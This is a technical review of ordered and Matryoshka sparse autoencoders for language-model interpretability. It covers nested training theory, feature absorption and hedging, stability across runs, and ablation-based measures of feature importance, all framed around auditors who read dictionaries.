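The linear autoencoders in these proofs have no sparsity rule and no more units than the input has dimensions. With K units, such a model finds the K-dimensional space that captures the most variance in the data. Its individual directions are arbitrary, because rotating them within that space leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the direction of greatest variance, then repeatedly picks the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Rippel and colleagues proved that nested dropout picks the same directions in the same order, apart from their signs. This holds when every length has a positive probability, no two of the variances are equal, and the decoder's directions are unit vectors at right angles to each other.

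The proof works because the PCA directions, taken in order, are the best choice at every prefix length. For three independent components with variances of 4, 1 and 0.25, adding them from largest to smallest leaves errors of 1.25, 0.25 and 0, a total of 1.5 over the three prefixes. The reverse order leaves 5, 4 and 0, a total of 9. Sparse dictionaries don't guarantee that one ordered set of features is best at every length, as the earlier example of a merged feature showed.

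In May 2026, Talukder and colleagues proved a version of the PCA result for a loss that sums over every prefix. They also showed that when the loss includes only some prefix lengths, such as 2, 4 and 8, it fixes the order of the blocks, but the directions inside each block can still rotate among themselves. In the linear case, including every length adds little computation, because all the prefix errors can be computed from the same few matrices.

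Changing the objective to Fisher's criterion makes full-prefix training recover the discriminant directions, which best separate labelled classes, in order from most to least effective. The criterion measures how far apart the class averages are, relative to the spread within each class.

Talukder and colleagues tested both objectives on artificial data for which the two have entirely different solutions. Of the 69 input numbers, 50 varied widely but contained no information about the class. The other 19 varied little within a class, but their averages differed between the 20 classes. Training for reconstruction found the high-variance directions in order, and training for class separation did the same for the discriminant directions. The order therefore depends on the training objective, as it depended on the error measure in water-filling. Training found the discriminant directions less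 accurately on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Talukder and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation, which is harder for Fisher's criterion.

Their last experiment trained a non-linear network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST through a bottleneck of 16 numbers. They measured each number's average size and how accurately a simple classifier could identify digits from that number alone. The rank correlation between these two measures was 0.956 with full-prefix training, and 0.850 with no prefixes but a penalty on size that grew along the list. If these are Spearman correlations, a number's two ranks typically differed by about 1.4 places with full-prefix training and 2.5 with the penalty. The full-prefix network came close to its full accuracy with 3 of the 16 numbers, while the penalty network needed about 6.

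Size was a good guide to usefulness for the task the network had learned, although the simple penalty also made the two agree nearly as well. The result is weak evidence about dictionaries with tens of thousands of features, because the bottleneck had only 16 numbers and no sparsity.

### Matryoshka SAEs order groups

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, brought nested training to SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Its loss adds up the errors of a few prefixes:

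L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², summed over the lengths m in M

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features, and M is the chosen set of prefix lengths. Another term helps revive features that have stopped firing. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), each prefix has its own version of this term, so a dead early feature is trained on the large error of a short prefix instead of the small error of the full dictionary.

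Bussmann and colleagues used lengths of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 for Gemma-2-2B. The encoder computes all the strengths once and keeps only the largest. The decoder adds up the contributions of the first 2,048 features and records the error, then adds the next 4,096 and records it again, and so on. This procedure increased training time by about 50%.

| Position in the dictionary | Features in the group | Prefixes that contain the group | Hours to inspect at five minutes each |
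|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,048 | 2,048 | 5 | 171 |
| 2,049 to 6,144 | 4,096 | 4 | 341 |
| 6,145 to 14,336 | 8,192 | 3 | 683 |
| 14,337 to 30,720 | 16,384 | 2 | 1,365 |
| 30,721 to 65,536 | 34,816 | 1 | 2,901 |

The loss orders these five groups but not the features inside them. Swapping features 1 and 2,000 changes none of the five reconstructions, because every prefix contains both, but swapping features 1 and 3,000 changes the reconstruction from the shortest prefix. An auditor with time for only 1,000 features would therefore have to choose which half of the first group to read by some other measure, such as energy. Sparsity does rule out the free rotations that linear models allow within a block, so the features in a group can have definite directions even though their order is arbitrary.

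Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing prefix lengths at random for each batch, but chose fixed lengths for Gemma because these scored slightly better. With random lengths, the average loss favours ordering features individually if every length can occur, even though each batch uses only a few lengths.

The first group tends to learn general concepts, since a short prefix has too few features to give every special case its own. Nested training also discourages feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature has taken over. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, who used a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 features had one that fired on female words, including the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. In a Matryoshka SAE, such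 a gap increases the reconstruction error if the "Lily" feature comes in a later group, because the shorter prefixes then have no feature that represents the name.

But pressure on the early features can also distort them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, point out that the first prefix is in effect a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs mix correlated concepts to reduce their error. They therefore multiply each prefix's error by an adjustable weight. If each prefix counts 0.75 times as much as the next longer one, the first group's total weight is about 3 times the last group's, instead of 5 times with equal weights. A ratio of about 0.75 beat equal weights on several of their benchmarks. In a toy model with one general concept and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the one-feature prefix gave an almost perfect dictionary. They also show that a single weight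 per prefix cannot always correct every feature at once.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAE++* that an error in an early, general feature can spread to the later, more specific features that build on it, because every longer prefix reuses the first directions. Their analysis shows only that this is possible.

### Ordered SAEs and the recovery theorem

The ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues includes every prefix length. Its loss is

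L = Σ p(ℓ) ‖X − D Λ_ℓ Top_m(Z)‖²

X contains a sample of activations, Z contains their feature strengths, and D contains the feature directions. Top_m keeps the m largest strengths for each activation, and Λ_ℓ sets the strength of every feature after the ℓ-th to zero. The method is nested dropout with a TopK rule, except that training covers every prefix length instead of sampling a few. An activation with m active features has at most m + 1 different prefix reconstructions, because adding an inactive feature doesn't change the reconstruction.

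The loss may have a strict order at its exact minimum, but small errors in that order barely increase it. For features at right angles, swapping neighbours k and k + 1 changes the loss by p(k) times the difference between their energies. Suppose all 65,536 lengths are equally likely and energy is inversely proportional to rank. Neighbours near rank 1,000 then differ in energy by about 0.1%, and swapping them changes the loss by about 0.000000015 times the energy of one of them.

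Wang and colleagues state a theorem about when this loss recovers the true features in order. It has these conditions:

- Every activation is an exact sum of at most m true features with non-negative strengths.
- In any set of up to 2m true directions, none is a combination of the others. This prevents two different sparse descriptions of the same activation.
- The true features are numbered by how often they fire, from most to least frequent.

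According to the theorem, every global minimum of the loss then consists of the true features, with their true strengths, in that order. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not satisfy these conditions. For example, real SAEs always leave some error.

The proof starts with a lemma that any dictionary minimising the nested loss also minimises the full dictionary's error, which can be zero under these conditions. A known uniqueness result then implies that the dictionary contains the true features in some order. Wang and colleagues conclude that this must be the order of frequency, because they numbered the true features that way. But the numbering is only a convention, and the loss depends on squared error, which involves a feature's strength as well as its frequency.

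### Why the order follows energy

Suppose feature A fires on 10% of inputs with a strength of 1, and feature B fires on 1% of inputs with a strength of 10. Their directions are at right angles and they never fire together. A has an energy of 0.1 and B an energy of 1.

| Order | Error with one feature | Error with two features |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1.0 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0.1 | 0 |

The loss is lower when B comes first, although A fires ten times as often. No combination of the two does better, because no single direction leaves an error below 0.1. The example meets all the theorem's conditions with m = 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

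A corrected version would order features by energy rather than frequency. If the features are at right angles and never fire together, the argument from PCA applies, and every prefix is best when it contains the features with the highest energy. Energy and frequency give the same order when features have similar strengths. In the toy data that Wang and colleagues used to test their method, every feature's strength came from the same distribution, so the experiment couldn't distinguish the two orders. The difference probably matters in real dictionaries, since Peter and Søgaard got better reconstructions by sorting on energy than on frequency.

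This helps auditors a little, because a rare feature can rank high if it is strong enough. But a feature that fires on one token in 10,000 must be about 32 times as strong as one that fires on one token in 10 to have the same energy.

### Overlapping and correlated features

The lemma also has a gap. Its proof assumes that some error remains when all the features are in use, then turns the last feature's direction slightly to reduce that error. This works only if the sum of the leftover errors, weighted by the last feature's strengths, points away from the feature's current direction. At a minimum the sum doesn't point away, because if it did, a small turn would reduce the error further. The proof therefore doesn't cover minima, which are the cases the lemma needs.

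The lemma fails in simple cases. Suppose legal text pushes activations along (1, 0) and recipes push them along (0.6, 0.8). Each is present on 10% of tokens with a strength of 1, they never occur together, and only one feature may be active at a time. In either order, the two true features leave an error of 0.1 when only the first is used and 0 when both are. With equal weights on the two prefixes, the loss is 0.05. Now suppose the first feature instead points halfway between the two concepts, along (0.89, 0.45), and the second is never active. The error is 0.04 at both lengths, so the loss is 0.04. The blend has the lower nested loss, although it leaves the full dictionary with an error that the true features avoid.

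Features that often fire together cause the same problem, even when they are at right angles. In the earlier merged-feature example, with equal weights on the two prefixes, the loss is 0.375 for the true pair and 0.1875 for the merged feature followed by one correction.

Chanin and colleagues observed such blends in trained SAEs. In one of their toy datasets, a general concept was present on 25% of inputs, and a specific concept was present on a fifth of those inputs and no others. An SAE with a single feature learned a mixture that contained about a quarter as much of the specific concept as of the general one. Minimising squared error directly gives nearly the same proportion, 0.24. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't help. The specific concept never occurs without the general one, so mixing it in doesn't make the feature fire more often.

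*HiPACE* (2026) argues that a Matryoshka SAE whose first prefix has one feature will use that feature for the general concept. The argument needs an extra assumption, such as suitably centred or symmetric data. Without it, the first feature can be a compromise that matches no single concept. An auditor who starts at the top of the list may therefore start with some of the hardest features to interpret.

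### Matching pursuit chooses an order for each input

Matching pursuit, a signal-processing method from 1993, doesn't need a fixed order. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use it as the encoder of an SAE. For each activation, the encoder works as follows:

1. Subtract a constant offset from the activation and call the result the remainder.
2. Multiply the remainder by every feature's direction and pick the feature with the largest product, which becomes its strength.
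3. Subtract that feature's contribution from the remainder.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

The dictionary from the first SAE example has legal text along (1, 0), French along (0, 1), recipes along (0.6, 0.8) and no offset. For the activation (3.1, 3.9), the encoder first picks recipes, as TopK did. It then picks legal text with a strength of 0.11, which reduces the squared error from 0.02 to 0.007. For the activation (3, 1), it picks legal text first and French second, which leaves no error. The recipe feature comes first for one activation and is not picked for the other, so it has no single rank.

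The error never rises between rounds, so the encoder can stop at any point and still have a usable description. But it chooses features greedily, so a good first choice can keep it from finding the best pair. In this example, legal text and French together would have described (3.1, 3.9) exactly.

*Rank Ordered Autoencoders* (2016) combines the two approaches. It sorts the outputs for each input and then applies a nested loss to the sorted list. The prefixes are nested, as in nested dropout, but a different feature can come first for each input.

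*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) compares matching pursuit with a Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with 20 concepts. Eleven were general, and three of these had three specific concepts each. The Matryoshka SAE kept the general and specific levels apart, but the directions it learned for related concepts on the same level pointed too far away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered the structure both between and within levels when concepts on the same level overlapped slightly or moderately, but did worse on both when the overlap was large.

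On MNIST images, Costa and colleagues found that the first rounds of matching pursuit tended to pick features with high average strength. These looked like whole digits, and later rounds added pen strokes. The strongest features tended to fire slightly less often than the others, so ranking by strength and by frequency would again give different lists.

An auditor could combine these separate orders into one list by sorting features by the average round in which the encoder picks them. But the average would hide a feature that usually comes late and comes first only on a few dangerous inputs. The separate orders are more useful to an auditor who already has a suspicious answer from the model and wants to know which features best describe the activations behind it. An auditor without such a lead must work through the whole dictionary, and still needs a single order to do so.

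## Experiments on whether the learned order is stable and the features are sound

An auditor can rely on a single order only if another training run would produce roughly the same order, and if the features near the top each represent one concept. Researchers have tested both conditions on synthetic data, where they know the true features, and on small language models. Ordered SAEs reproduce their feature order more consistently across training runs than Matryoshka SAEs do, but they reproduce later features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs have cleaner features than ordinary SAEs on most benchmarks, although their short prefixes tend to blend related concepts.

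### Synthetic data with a known order

Wang and colleagues used 100 true features to generate 100,000 artificial activations of 80 numbers each. Each activation was a sum of five features. The chance of drawing the j-th feature was proportional to 1/j^1.2, a version of Zipf's law, which describes how word frequencies fall with rank. They trained ten SAEs of each type from different random starting weights and compared each one with the true features.

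The comparison has two steps. The first pairs each learned feature with one true feature so that the average cosine similarity of the pairs is as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Wang and colleagues call this average stability. The second step takes the two positions in each pair, calls their difference d, and computes Spearman's rank correlation for K features:

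1 − 6 Σ d² / (K(K² − 1))

They call this orderedness. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Type of SAE | Order agreement with the truth | Similarity to true features | Similarity between runs | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TopK | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.026 |
| Matryoshka, fixed prefixes | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random prefixes | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.031 |
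| Ordered | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.007 |

The ordered SAE did far better than the others, but an agreement of 0.73 is still loose. It means a feature's learned position typically differs from its true position by about 21 places out of 100, compared with 41 for a random order.

The Matryoshka SAEs probably scored low because they had not found the true features. When the average similarity is only 0.5, many of the pairs have little in common, so their positions mean little. Matryoshka SAEs also order only groups of features, but this doesn't explain the low scores, because five equal groups that each contained the right features in shuffled order would have scored 0.96.

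The ordered SAE's low error is odd, because ordered training adds constraints that should make reconstruction harder. Wang and colleagues were also surprised, and ran a second test with 32 true features in 16 dimensions and three features active at a time. In this test, the ordered SAE had a higher error than the plain ones. When the true features had nearly equal frequencies, the ordered SAE no longer recovered them better than the TopK and Matryoshka SAEs, and all three reached a similarity of about 0.9. The ordered SAE still had an advantage in order, but a smaller one, with an order agreement of about 0.5.

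The second test also showed that reconstruction error can be low even when an SAE fails on rare features, because those features contribute little to the average. A measure that weighted every true feature equally, however often it fired, was a much better indicator of whether an SAE had found the true dictionary.

*SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark from February 2026, is much larger and closer to real activations. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two-thirds of the true features belong to trees in which a specific feature can fire only when its more general parent does. The recommended SAE has just 4,096 features, because real SAEs probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

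The benchmark measures how closely the learned directions match the true ones and how well each learned feature detects its true counterpart, but it doesn't score the order of the features. The detection score, F1, is high only if a feature fires on most of the right inputs and few of the wrong ones. Matryoshka SAEs led on both measures, with a best F1 of about 0.88. Classifiers trained on labelled examples did clearly better, reaching 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The trees may favour Matryoshka training, which is designed for such hierarchies. The Matryoshka SAEs' lead also shrank when only 15 features could be active at once, apparently because many of their features then almost never fired.

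Matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly. When the benchmark represented the same features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, matching pursuit explained more of the variance but found the true features less well. It apparently reduced its error by using chance overlaps between directions. An auditor who chose a dictionary by reconstruction error alone would have picked matching pursuit, even though it was one of the worst for identifying the true features.

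### Agreement between runs on language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare training runs with each other. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed prefixes on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had 4,096 features, and they trained each type from nine random starts. Order agreement reached almost 0.8 between ordered SAEs, compared with about 0.5 between Matryoshka SAEs. Within the first 128 features, the Matryoshka SAEs' agreement was close to zero, as expected, because those features formed a single group.

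If the figure of 0.8 held for the whole dictionary, a feature's position would typically differ by about 750 places between runs. Two auditors who started with the first 1,000 features from different runs would therefore read noticeably different sets of features.

Features further down the order were also less repeatable. Ordered SAEs agreed better than random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs when the comparison covered only the early features, but this reversed at a prefix length somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it reversed at about 128, or 3% of the dictionary. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared versions with similar errors.

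A further experiment suggests why the later features agree so poorly. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on two different text collections, the Pile and Dolma. With different random starts, agreement was 0.1 to 0.2 lower than when both SAEs were trained on the same collection. With the same random start, order agreement between ordered SAEs was close to 1 and the similarity of their features was about 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the later features, which hardly move from their starting weights during training. An auditor who reads far down an ordered dictionary may therefore be reading features that mostly reflect the random initialisation. Unit sweeping, which they used in the first synthetic test but not on language models, might help.

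The same problem complicates an encouraging result. Wang and colleagues tested what a small dictionary misses by adding features from a dictionary of 65,536 to one of 4,096. They counted a feature as new if adding it reduced the reconstruction error. By this count, 74% of features were new for ordinary SAEs, 53% for random-prefix Matryoshka SAEs and 34% for ordered SAEs. They conclude that small ordered dictionaries miss less. But a barely trained feature would also fail to reduce the error, so the result could instead mean that the large ordered dictionary contains many useless features.

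Unordered SAEs can also learn similar features from run to run. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, trained seven types of SAE, each with 16,384 features, on the small model Pythia-160M and tuned each type for agreement between runs. Plain TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of about 0.80. They and the closely related BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, scored higher than the other five types, including a Matryoshka SAE.

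For TopK SAEs, agreement depended strongly on how often a feature fired:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Features with similar directions also had similar labels. A language model rated how closely the automatic labels of two features matched in meaning. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. An auditor could therefore reuse many labels for frequent features after retraining an SAE, but would have to recheck the labels for rare features.

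Nested training tends to put frequent features first, so frequency alone could explain some of the repeatability at the top of an ordered dictionary. A plain TopK SAE sorted by energy after training might have an equally repeatable order. Wang and colleagues' comparisons don't include this baseline, so it is unclear how much ordered training improves on sorting.

### Absorption in Matryoshka SAEs

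Features can be hard to interpret even when their learned order is repeatable. Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka SAEs for feature absorption, comparing them with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size (65,536 features) on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B.

The test uses the first letters of words because the right answer is easy to check. A classifier learns to predict a word's first letter from the model's activations. The researchers then find the SAE feature for each letter and measure how often it fails to fire on a word starting with that letter while a feature for that specific word fires instead. With 40 active features per token, this absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. On average, the Matryoshka SAE needed one feature per letter and the BatchTopK SAE needed three.

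Absorption can mislead an auditor who starts with the highest-ranked features. Suppose a general deception feature does not fire on forged test results because a feature at rank 40,000 fires on them instead. An auditor who switches off the general feature and sees no change in how the model reports tests would wrongly conclude that deception is not involved. Low absorption makes that mistake less likely, although nobody has shown that a result for first letters carries over to concepts like deception.

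The Matryoshka SAE took longer to train and explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than the BatchTopK SAE (70% against 72%). Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions worsened its predictions about equally for both types, at least with larger numbers of active features. Matryoshka SAEs also improved or held steady on most measures as their dictionaries grew, whereas other types often got worse. Matryoshka SAEs showed no clear advantage on small models that had learned only chess or Othello, where researchers know which features of the board to look for.

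The proposal to read a dictionary from the top depends especially on the short prefixes. Bussmann and colleagues compared the five prefixes of one Matryoshka SAE, from 2,304 to 36,864 features, with five separately trained BatchTopK SAEs matched in size and number of active features. The separate SAEs explained more of the variance and preserved the model's predictions better, though the second gap shrank as the prefixes got longer. An auditor who starts with a short prefix therefore gives up some accuracy compared with training a small SAE, but can read past the first 2,304 features without starting again on a new dictionary.

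Finer ordering seems to have larger drawbacks. When Bussmann and colleagues used ten groups instead of five, absorption fell slightly, but the model's predictions suffered more and automatic labels scored lower. Three groups preserved predictions better but allowed more absorption. The ten-group version also had much smaller early groups, so the number of groups may not be the only cause. Still, an ordered SAE has thousands of prefixes, which may be one reason Wang and colleagues found slightly worse reconstruction.

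### Hedging in short prefixes

Short prefixes act as narrow dictionaries, which mix correlated concepts, as the earlier toy examples showed. Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. Narrowing a dictionary makes hedging worse but lessens absorption, so a Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption at the risk of more hedging.

To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths, added 64 new features to each and continued training. If an old feature contained part of a concept that now has its own feature, that part should move out of the old feature. They measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones, compared with a copy that trained for just as long without the additions. They also subtracted the shift expected along 64 random directions.

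On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far higher in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer than in wider ones, and some remained at 65,536. The first group in Bussmann and colleagues' main Matryoshka SAE has 2,048 features. Chanin and colleagues didn't measure hedging inside such a group. The amount there could differ because the group also has to support the longer prefixes.

One experiment added a single feature to an SAE that had 8,192. The new feature learned to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing feature that changed most had represented "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to style sheets and other files. Before the addition, it had apparently also represented part of the style-sheet concept.

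Hedging could mislead a reader. Suppose a feature for chemistry questions also includes a rarer concept, questions about nerve agents, at 24% of the weight, which is about the proportion in Chanin and colleagues' toy example. If both concepts have a strength of 1 and directions at right angles, the feature fires with a strength of 0.97 on ordinary chemistry questions and 1.21 on those about nerve agents. A reader who looked only at the texts on which it fires most strongly would then see only nerve agents and give the feature an alarming label, although it mostly responds to ordinary chemistry. The blend might help an auditor notice the rare concept, but switching the feature off would disturb both concepts.

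When two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature for one instead contains a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't remove this effect in the toy experiments. An auditor who finds something suspicious in an early feature should therefore look for the same concept in a wider dictionary before deciding what the feature represents.

### The cost of keeping concepts apart

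Better training may not be able to remove blending without worsening rate or distortion. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, from May 2026, treats polysemanticity, the mixing of several concepts in one feature, as a third quantity alongside those two. It measures polysemanticity as 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between a feature and its closest true concept, averaged over all features. The average is 0 when each feature matches a single concept. The rate is the number of active features, as before.

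The main theorem says that a stricter limit on mixing can never lower the minimum rate at a given error, or the minimum error at a given rate. This follows from the definitions, since a stricter limit only removes options. Mencattini and colleagues also prove that, in their toy model, if the best SAE at a given rate mixes concepts, any unmixed SAE that reconstructs equally well must use more active features. The Matryoshka results fit this pattern. With the same number of active features, the SAE with less absorption explained two percentage points less of the variance.

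The toy model also gives a condition for blending two concepts into one feature. Suppose a dictionary has a feature for French but no room for one for legal text. Adding the full legal direction to the French feature reduces the error exactly when more than half of the French tokens are also legal text. The condition depends only on this share, so the concepts need not be correlated. If 60% of all tokens are legal text and French is independent of it, the blend still reduces the error.

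This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues, who blame correlation, but Mencattini and colleagues' model leaves out the constant offset that a real SAE adds to every reconstruction. In Chanin and colleagues' experiment with two independent concepts, a one-feature SAE learned one concept cleanly, and the offset accounted for the other's average contribution. Correlation may therefore be the better guide for real SAEs. Mencattini and colleagues' model also allows only all-or-nothing blends, so its threshold of one half doesn't apply to partial ones like the 24% mixture.

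They also question the benchmarks for judging whether features are clean. They took published SAEs for Gemma and looked for pairs in which one SAE reconstructed at least as well as the other with no more active features. The theorem suggests that this SAE should mix concepts more. The common measure of absorption agreed with that prediction in about half of the pairs, and a score based on automatic labels contradicted it in 89%.

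This is a weak test of any single measure, because the theorem is about the best possible SAEs, and trained SAEs may fall short of them. Absorption is also a specific fault, not a general measure of mixing. The drop from 0.49 to 0.05 is therefore good evidence that Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but it doesn't show that each feature represents one concept.

### Prefixes in Gemma Scope 2

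McDougall and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used Matryoshka training for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2. The release also includes multi-layer models, which use one dictionary to describe activations at several layers at once. These models take a lot of compute to train, so the team wanted to start them from features that the single-layer SAEs had already learned. Because they couldn't include every feature from every layer, they took a prefix from each SAE.

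The prefixes for different layers contained largely the same features, because a concept that matters at one layer often matters at the next. An auditor who read the first 1,000 features at each of several layers would therefore spend much of the time on concepts already covered.

The team's solution goes through the layers in order:

1. Choose features from the start of the earliest layer's dictionary.
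2. For each chosen feature, find the most similar feature in each later layer's dictionary and mark it as covered. Similarity here is the product of the early feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder direction, which indicates how strongly the first would activate the second.
3. At the next layer, choose from the start of the dictionary again, but skip the features marked as covered.

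McDougall and colleagues report much better coverage as a result, but don't say how many duplicates they avoided. The chosen features changed fairly little when the multi-layer model was trained further, which suggests they were a good starting point.

Auditors could use the same procedure to avoid reviewing a concept twice, but the most similar feature at a later layer doesn't always represent the same concept. If a feature for lies in fiction were matched to a later feature for lies to the user, the auditor would skip the more worrying of the two. Setting a minimum similarity, or at least glancing at the labels of skipped features, would reduce this risk.

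The earliest features in a dictionary may also be harder to interpret than the rest. In Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs, early features fired more often than late ones, and McDougall and colleagues found that frequent features scored slightly worse on automatic interpretability tests than rare ones. To limit the problem, McDougall and colleagues added a training penalty on features that fired very often, which eliminated all features that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They still list as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs solve feature splitting, in which one general concept splits into many narrow features as the dictionary grows.

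### Repeatability and influence on behaviour

Comparing runs can show that an order is repeatable, and tests on known concepts can show that features are cleaner, but neither measures how much the highly ranked features influence the model's behavior. For example, sorting features by how often they fire would also give a fairly repeatable order, with punctuation features near the top.

Bussmann and colleagues came closer to measuring influence in some of their tests. They set the features for one concept to zero and checked whether this disrupted the detection of that concept while leaving others intact. Matryoshka SAEs did better at this than all the other types. But the tests measured the accuracy of separate classifiers that read the activations, and a model can hold information that it never uses in its answers. Researchers can measure the model's own predictions by putting whole reconstructions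 back into it, but the result covers thousands of features at once. To find out whether rank predicts influence, they have to ablate features at different ranks and measure how the model's output changes.

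## Experiments on whether highly ranked features drive behaviour

Nobody appears to have ablated features at successive ranks of an ordered dictionary to test whether earlier features affect the model's output more. Researchers have come closest with unordered dictionaries, by ranking features by their effect on outputs and checking whether the top of the ranking is reliable. In seven of ten language models, the features with the largest measured effects were less likely than average to reappear when researchers retrained the dictionary, although most of this shortfall was an easily fixed artefact.

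### Measuring a feature's effect on outputs

Ablation is the most direct measure. The researcher runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without one feature. The usual score is the change in cross-entropy, the negative log of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If ablation lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4, cross-entropy rises by 0.22 nats.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a better measure for an audit than cross-entropy, which ignores how the model divides probability among tokens other than the true one. Suppose the true token has a probability of 0.5, a polite alternative 0.4 and an insult 0.1, and ablating a feature swaps the last two probabilities. Cross-entropy stays the same, although the insult is now four times as likely. KL divergence compares the two full distributions, and here it is 0.42 nats. It is also never negative, so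 when it is averaged over tokens, improvements on some can't offset damage on others.

Ablating features one at a time is slow because, with 65,536 features and a sample of 32,768 tokens, the model has to process up to 2.1 billion tokens. Gradient-based attribution gives a rough score for every feature from one forward and one backward pass through the sample. The backward pass computes the slope of the loss with respect to each feature's strength. Multiplying that slope by the strength estimates how much the loss would change if the strength were set to zero.

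This estimate fails when a feature's effect levels off. Suppose the true token competes with one alternative, and a feature with strength 7 raises the log-odds of the true token from 0 to 7. The model gives the true token a probability of 99.9%, so the slope is close to zero and the estimated effect is 0.006 nats. Removing the feature would raise the loss by 0.69 nats, over 100 times as much. Integrated gradients, a slower method, reduces this error by averaging the slopes at many strengths between zero and the actual value.

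Ablation can underrate features that compensate for one another. If a second feature also adds 7 to the log-odds, removing either one barely changes the loss, while removing both still raises it by 0.69 nats. Both features would rank near the bottom even though the prediction depends on them. Ablation can also overrate features that cancel each other, because removing one exposes the other's effect.

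### Training a dictionary against the model's outputs

Instead of measuring effects afterwards, researchers can train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions in the first place. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers and trained the SAE to minimise the KL divergence from the original predictions. The language model itself stayed fixed. They compared three kinds of SAE on the small model GPT-2, chosen to do similar damage to its predictions:

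| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on activations therefore uses many features to represent details that hardly affect the predictions. Reading the third dictionary at five minutes per feature would take 1,250 hours, compared with 2,167 for the first. Automatic labels worked at least as well for the third as for the first, but training with the new methods took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

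A more serious drawback of training on outputs alone is that the later layers' activations ended up far from their original values, so the modified model may reach the same predictions through different computations. Separate runs also learned quite different features. An auditor using such a dictionary might therefore be studying a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. The third kind of SAE avoids most of these problems by also penalising errors in the later layers' activations, and its features were similar from run to run.

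None of these SAEs orders its features. A nested version could use the KL divergence of each prefix as its loss, which would make the order better match the features' effects on outputs. The order would still reflect average effects over the training text.

### The features with the largest effects recur least

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in most of the models they tested, the features ranked highest by ablation were less likely than others to recur across training runs. If ablation identified the features that matter most to a model, those features should recur most often. They trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B, usually from five random starts. They then ablated each live feature in turn and ranked the features by how much cross-entropy rose. They counted a feature as recurring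 if another run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of a random 50. The table gives recurrence rates for eight of the models. The second column shows the share of activation variance along a single direction, and the last two show the results of two remedies described below.

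| Model | Variance in one direction | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, direction removed before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 47% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 66% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 63% | 6% | 90% | 92% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 62% | 4% | 96% | 95.5% |
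| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 49% | 13% | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 58% | 87% | 96% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 58% | 92% | 92% | 94.5% |

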